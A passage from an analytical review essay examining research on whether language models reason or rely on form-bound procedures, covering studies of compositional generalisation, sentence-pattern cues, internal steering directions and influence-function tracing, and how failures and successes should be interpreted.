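This is a clear case of a form-bound procedure, but the training data encouraged it. Whenever the first operation was a rotation, the second was a replacement, so a model could ignore the second instruction without making a mistake. The models could handle unseen combinations after further training in which only about 0.015% of the data was new. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of how much models depend on similar examples. The result also suggests that the models could already perform both operations and only needed a few examples in which the second instruction mattered.

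Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four.

The paper also offers a mathematical argument. If no single error can cost more than B, then with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data,

where Δ measures how far the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. But this is only an upper limit. It doesn't say that error must rise with Δ, and once Δ reaches ½, the limit is at least B, which no error can exceed anyway. For a combination absent from the training data, Δ is 1, so the formula says nothing about whether the model will succeed.

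The models trained from scratch behaved similarly at every size from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B showed the same trends after further training on the letter strings. This partly answers the objection that such small models may not behave like large ones, but the variety of training matters as well. A leading model has been trained on instructions combined in countless ways, and narrow extra training may replace a flexible way of combining them with a rigid one. GPT-5 correctly answered 84% of O'Brien and colleagues' changed-arithmetic questions when given a one-sentence rule and no examples. A closer comparison would be to describe "replace" and "rotate" to such a model in words and ask for rotate–rotate.

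### Harder, combined and unfamiliar mathematics

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, started with a model that already knew language and mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and controlled only its final training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Each experiment had 1,000 training problems and tested one of three kinds of generalisation:

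| Kind | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on a harder case | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional: two separately trained skills together | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
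| Transformative: a different method | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 each of c, a and b |

One can solve the five-letter problem by cases. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, or 130 in total. For the n-letter problem, it is much quicker to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

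Training helped most with harder cases of the same problem. On one type of logic puzzle, the untrained model scored 30%. Training raised accuracy by 61 points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points at the next level up. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.

Training helped much less with combining skills than with using a single skill. It raised accuracy on one skill, working with rotated polygons, by nearly 70 points from 13%, but accuracy on problems that combined two trained skills mostly rose by about 6 points or less. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a related one.

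On problems that needed a new method, the trained model usually scored close to zero. The untrained model solved 70% of the unconventional problems about the rank of a matrix, and training lowered that score by 30 points while raising the score on conventional rank problems by 56. This fits a form-bound procedure well, because strengthening the usual method hurt performance on problems it didn't suit.

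The low scores on other transformative problems are harder to interpret, because some would be very difficult for anyone. One asks for a solution of x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. The trick is to substitute x = t − 2/t, which turns the equation into

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4.

The substitution gives a quadratic in t⁵ (the paper has t²), which leads to the root x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5). Few people would think of this substitution without having seen it before. A useful control would be an equally difficult problem that the familiar method can solve.

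Sun and colleagues contrast the model's trouble combining skills with the way mathematicians work, and mention Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. This is a very high standard for a small model trained on 1,000 practice problems. A fairer comparison would be with people who have just learned two skills separately, since Gick and Holyoak's participants often failed to use a story they had just read. Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, but only on increasingly difficult problems, where accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero. The findings about combining skills and changing methods come from 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

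### Sentence patterns as cues

Something in the question has to trigger a form-bound procedure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied one possible trigger, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. A model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has a similar pattern of parts of speech.

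To study this effect under control, they took several kinds of fact from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, and gave each kind its own sentence pattern. For countries, the sentence might say that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. They trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples, then tested facts both in their usual pattern and in the pattern for another kind of fact. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

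| Wording | Usual pattern | Another kind's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Some words replaced with synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Some words replaced with antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Same meaning, different grammar | 84% | 50% |
| Random words, same grammar | 13% | 24% |

Reversing the meaning of key words barely affected accuracy in the usual pattern, so the model made little use of their meaning. But accuracy fell to 13% when the words were random, so grammar alone was not enough.

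Relying on the pattern was reasonable in this experiment, because Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague sentences that did not reveal the subject. If a film "has a fundamental association with" something, that could be its director, its genre or its country, and the pattern may be the only sign of which one the question is about. A model that learned to use the pattern had learned the task correctly. The experiment shows that a model can pick up such a cue, but not how often ordinary training teaches one.

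Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using question templates from a public training collection. They usually could not tell which templates a model had seen with which questions, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it did not. They then replaced some words in the templates with synonyms. When judging whether a text is positive or negative, GPT-4o scored 69% with the familiar templates and 36% with the unfamiliar ones.

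A gap is almost inevitable with this method, because the model had already failed with every template counted as unfamiliar. Some of GPT-4o-mini's scores on this task also seem to come from only eight or nine prompts, since all of them are multiples of an eighth or a ninth. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o speculative because they don't know whether it was trained on this collection. They also tested no reasoning models.

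### Looking inside the model

Another way to tell the accounts apart is to examine a model while it answers. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these vectors over questions that mainly need reasoning, such as those in GSM8K, and over questions that mainly need memory, such as factual trivia. The difference between the two averages is a direction:

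r = average vector for reasoning questions − average vector for memory questions.

GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in one large set required. The correlation between these ratings and the vectors' positions along r was 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B.

The researchers then changed the vectors while the models were answering, replacing each vector h with h + αr. A positive α pushed the vector towards the reasoning questions, and a negative α pushed it towards the memory questions. Pushing towards reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the reasoning part of that set from 29.2% to 44.7%, but raised Mistral's only from 20.8% to 21.7%. On GSM8K, the four models gained between 0.8 and 4.1 points.

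The most relevant result comes from GSM8K and its shifted version, GSM-Symbolic. Pushing the models' internal vectors away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a very slight push improved GSM8K scores a little. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly recalled its answers. This result is more informative than a score gap because the same change inside the model affected the two sets differently. However, GSM-Symbolic uses larger numbers, so any disturbance might have lowered accuracy more there. Pushing the vectors equally far in a random direction would test that explanation.

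The direction may also reflect a question's topic more than how the model answers it. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found that one direction in a small Qwen model separated 200 mathematics questions from 200 factual ones with 99.75% accuracy, but a simple program that used only the questions' vocabulary reached 96%. Hong and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since their direction worked across subjects and in both English and Chinese, and changing it affected accuracy. Still, pushing the model towards representing a question as mathematical could also improve its answers to mathematics questions.

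Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. In that version, a single direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it differed from the original model's direction by about 63 degrees on average. Nabi did not train that version, so other differences between the two models may explain some of the change. Whatever the cause, a direction found in one model may not measure reasoning in a later version.

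One of Hong and colleagues' examples also shows that more reasoning isn't always better. They asked Llama 3 8B how fast a sound wave of frequency 4f travels through air if a wave of frequency f travels at speed v. The model worked through a calculation and answered v/4. When they pushed it towards relying on memory, it correctly answered v, because the speed of sound in air doesn't depend on frequency. All four models studied were small, and the questions had short answers, so these findings may not apply to reasoning models.

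### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which documents in the training data had contributed to an answer. The direct method would be to retrain the model without each document, which is far too expensive. They instead estimated what would happen if a document x counted slightly more in training:

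influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and f measures how probable the answer is under the model. L is the model's error in predicting the document, and the gradients ∇f and ∇L show how f and L change with the parameters. The matrix H⁻¹ adjusts for how much changing each parameter would increase the error on the rest of the training data.

The study examined two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from their training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line.

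For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced one slope question usually influenced others too, and the most influential ones often gave a method for finding a slope, as a formula or in code. Each document also had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one.

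This is good evidence that the mathematical answers don't come from recall. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models use a generalisable strategy, drawing on procedures from many documents. But their questions varied the numbers within a few familiar types of problem, so a procedure that works only on questions that look like slope problems would produce the same evidence. A researcher could distinguish the two by tracing which documents influenced a model's answers to the pipes problem and to its version about printers. If the same documents about pipes and tanks influenced both answers, the model would probably be using one procedure, either directly or by translating the printer problem into one about pipes.

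Models can also learn useful procedures from text with no subject matter. *Procedural Pretraining* reports that training a model first on sequences of balanced brackets raised its accuracy from 10% to 98% at finding an item in a long context.

### Three positions on the gaps

Researchers who know all these results can still disagree about what they mean. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model learns to write steps like those in its training data, so it does well on similar questions and fails as they become less similar. They call this apparent reasoning "a brittle mirage". Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from GSM-Symbolic. This view explains why early models added better in base 8 than in base 9, but it less easily explains Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at planning with random names.

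Defenders of the pattern-matching view can reply that the tasks still resembled the training data in structure, or that developers had trained the model on disguised problems. Either may be true. But no result could count against their view if they treat every success as evidence that the task was close to the training data and every failure as evidence that it was far from it. To test the view, researchers have to measure that similarity before seeing the scores. Zhao and colleagues could do this for their letter strings but acknowledge that they can't for commercial models.

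Another view is that reasoning and pattern-matching are a false dichotomy. People also reason better about familiar or believable content, as Lampinen and colleagues found with syllogisms and card problems, but we don't conclude from this that people can't reason. Wu and colleagues similarly see reasoning and reciting as a continuum. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why people and models apparently don't always depend on the same content, or depend on it for the same reasons. For example, shuffling the alphabet in letter-string puzzles, or moving the blank in a grid of digits, hurt the GPT models much more than people.

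The third position is that the small gaps of newer models show general competence. Corrêa and colleagues make a limited version of this claim, that Gemini's planning can't be reduced to remembering domains. Anyone who makes a broader claim has to explain why gaps remain large elsewhere, such as GPT-5's gaps on renamed planning tasks and on competition problems told as complex stories.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Hong and colleagues define memorisation as poor performance on altered versions of familiar questions, so a score gap can't be independent evidence of memorisation in their sense. Ruis and colleagues expect reasoning to draw a little on each of many documents. Sun and colleagues look for the ability to abandon a familiar method, and Mirzadeh and colleagues look for perfect consistency on simple questions. Suppose a model learned to calculate slopes from thousands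 of documents, but sometimes makes mistakes and can't abandon the method when it doesn't fit. It would count as reasoning only by Ruis and colleagues' standard.

### From failure to "no reasoning"

A wrong answer shows a lack of reasoning only if a model that reasons would have answered correctly. That requires a sound question, wording the model understands, enough room to write the solution, and few enough steps that small errors don't accumulate. Many of the tests fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

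A model can also do correct work and still give a wrong final answer. Sun and colleagues had o4-mini analyse DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In about 38% of its wrong responses at the lowest level of difficulty, R1 had reached the right answer and then changed it. On the matrix problems it got wrong, calculation fell from about 65% of its reasoning to below 40% as the problems got harder, and guessing took up a larger share. But the calculations it did make became more accurate. R1 seems to have failed partly because it stopped calculating, which is a different weakness from being unable to calculate.

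A model's particular wrong answer is usually more informative than the fact that it failed, so a test that reports only accuracy leaves out useful evidence. Suppose a model with a form-bound procedure fails the half-rate pipes question 90% of the time, and a model with a general procedure fails it 30% of the time. A failure then favours the form-bound account by 3 to 1. Suppose also that the form-bound model answers "6 hours", the result of the usual method, in 80% of its attempts, and the general model does so in 2%. That answer favours the form-bound account by 40 to 1. Any other wrong answer favours the *general* account by almost 3 to 1, because the general model gives one in 28% of its attempts and the form-bound model in 10%.

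Even strong evidence that a model uses a procedure tied to a question's form applies only to the kind of question tested. It shows that the model doesn't always reason from the stated conditions, but the model may still reason from them on other problems.

### From success to "reasoning"

A model can reach the right answer through the wrong steps. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the training data contained only replace–rotate, and the test asked for rotate–replace. Every final answer was right, but every intermediate string was wrong. The models were still doing replace–rotate, which gives the same result because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. Similarly, in *OMEGA*, scores on one set of transformative problems rose 10 points after training. When Sun and colleagues read the solutions, they found that the model was still using the conventional method, which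 happened to work on some of the simpler problems.

When a model's answer and steps are both right, its success rules out only procedures that depend on something the shift removed. A model that solves a planning task with random names doesn't need the usual names, but it may still depend on the usual rules. It would probably succeed whether it translated the task into its familiar form or used a general procedure, so a right answer hardly favours one explanation over the other. Repeating the test with ten more sets of random names wouldn't help much, because each set removes the same clue. Changing a rule without drawing attention to it would be more informative.

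Teachers judge pupils in much the same way. A pupil who can solve the pipes problem, the printers problem and the half-rate problem probably understands how rates combine, even if the pupil has practised with fractions. It would be just as unfair to require that a model's success not depend on its training. But a model has usually seen far more worked problems than any pupil, so the same three right answers are weaker evidence that it could solve a problem unlike any of them.
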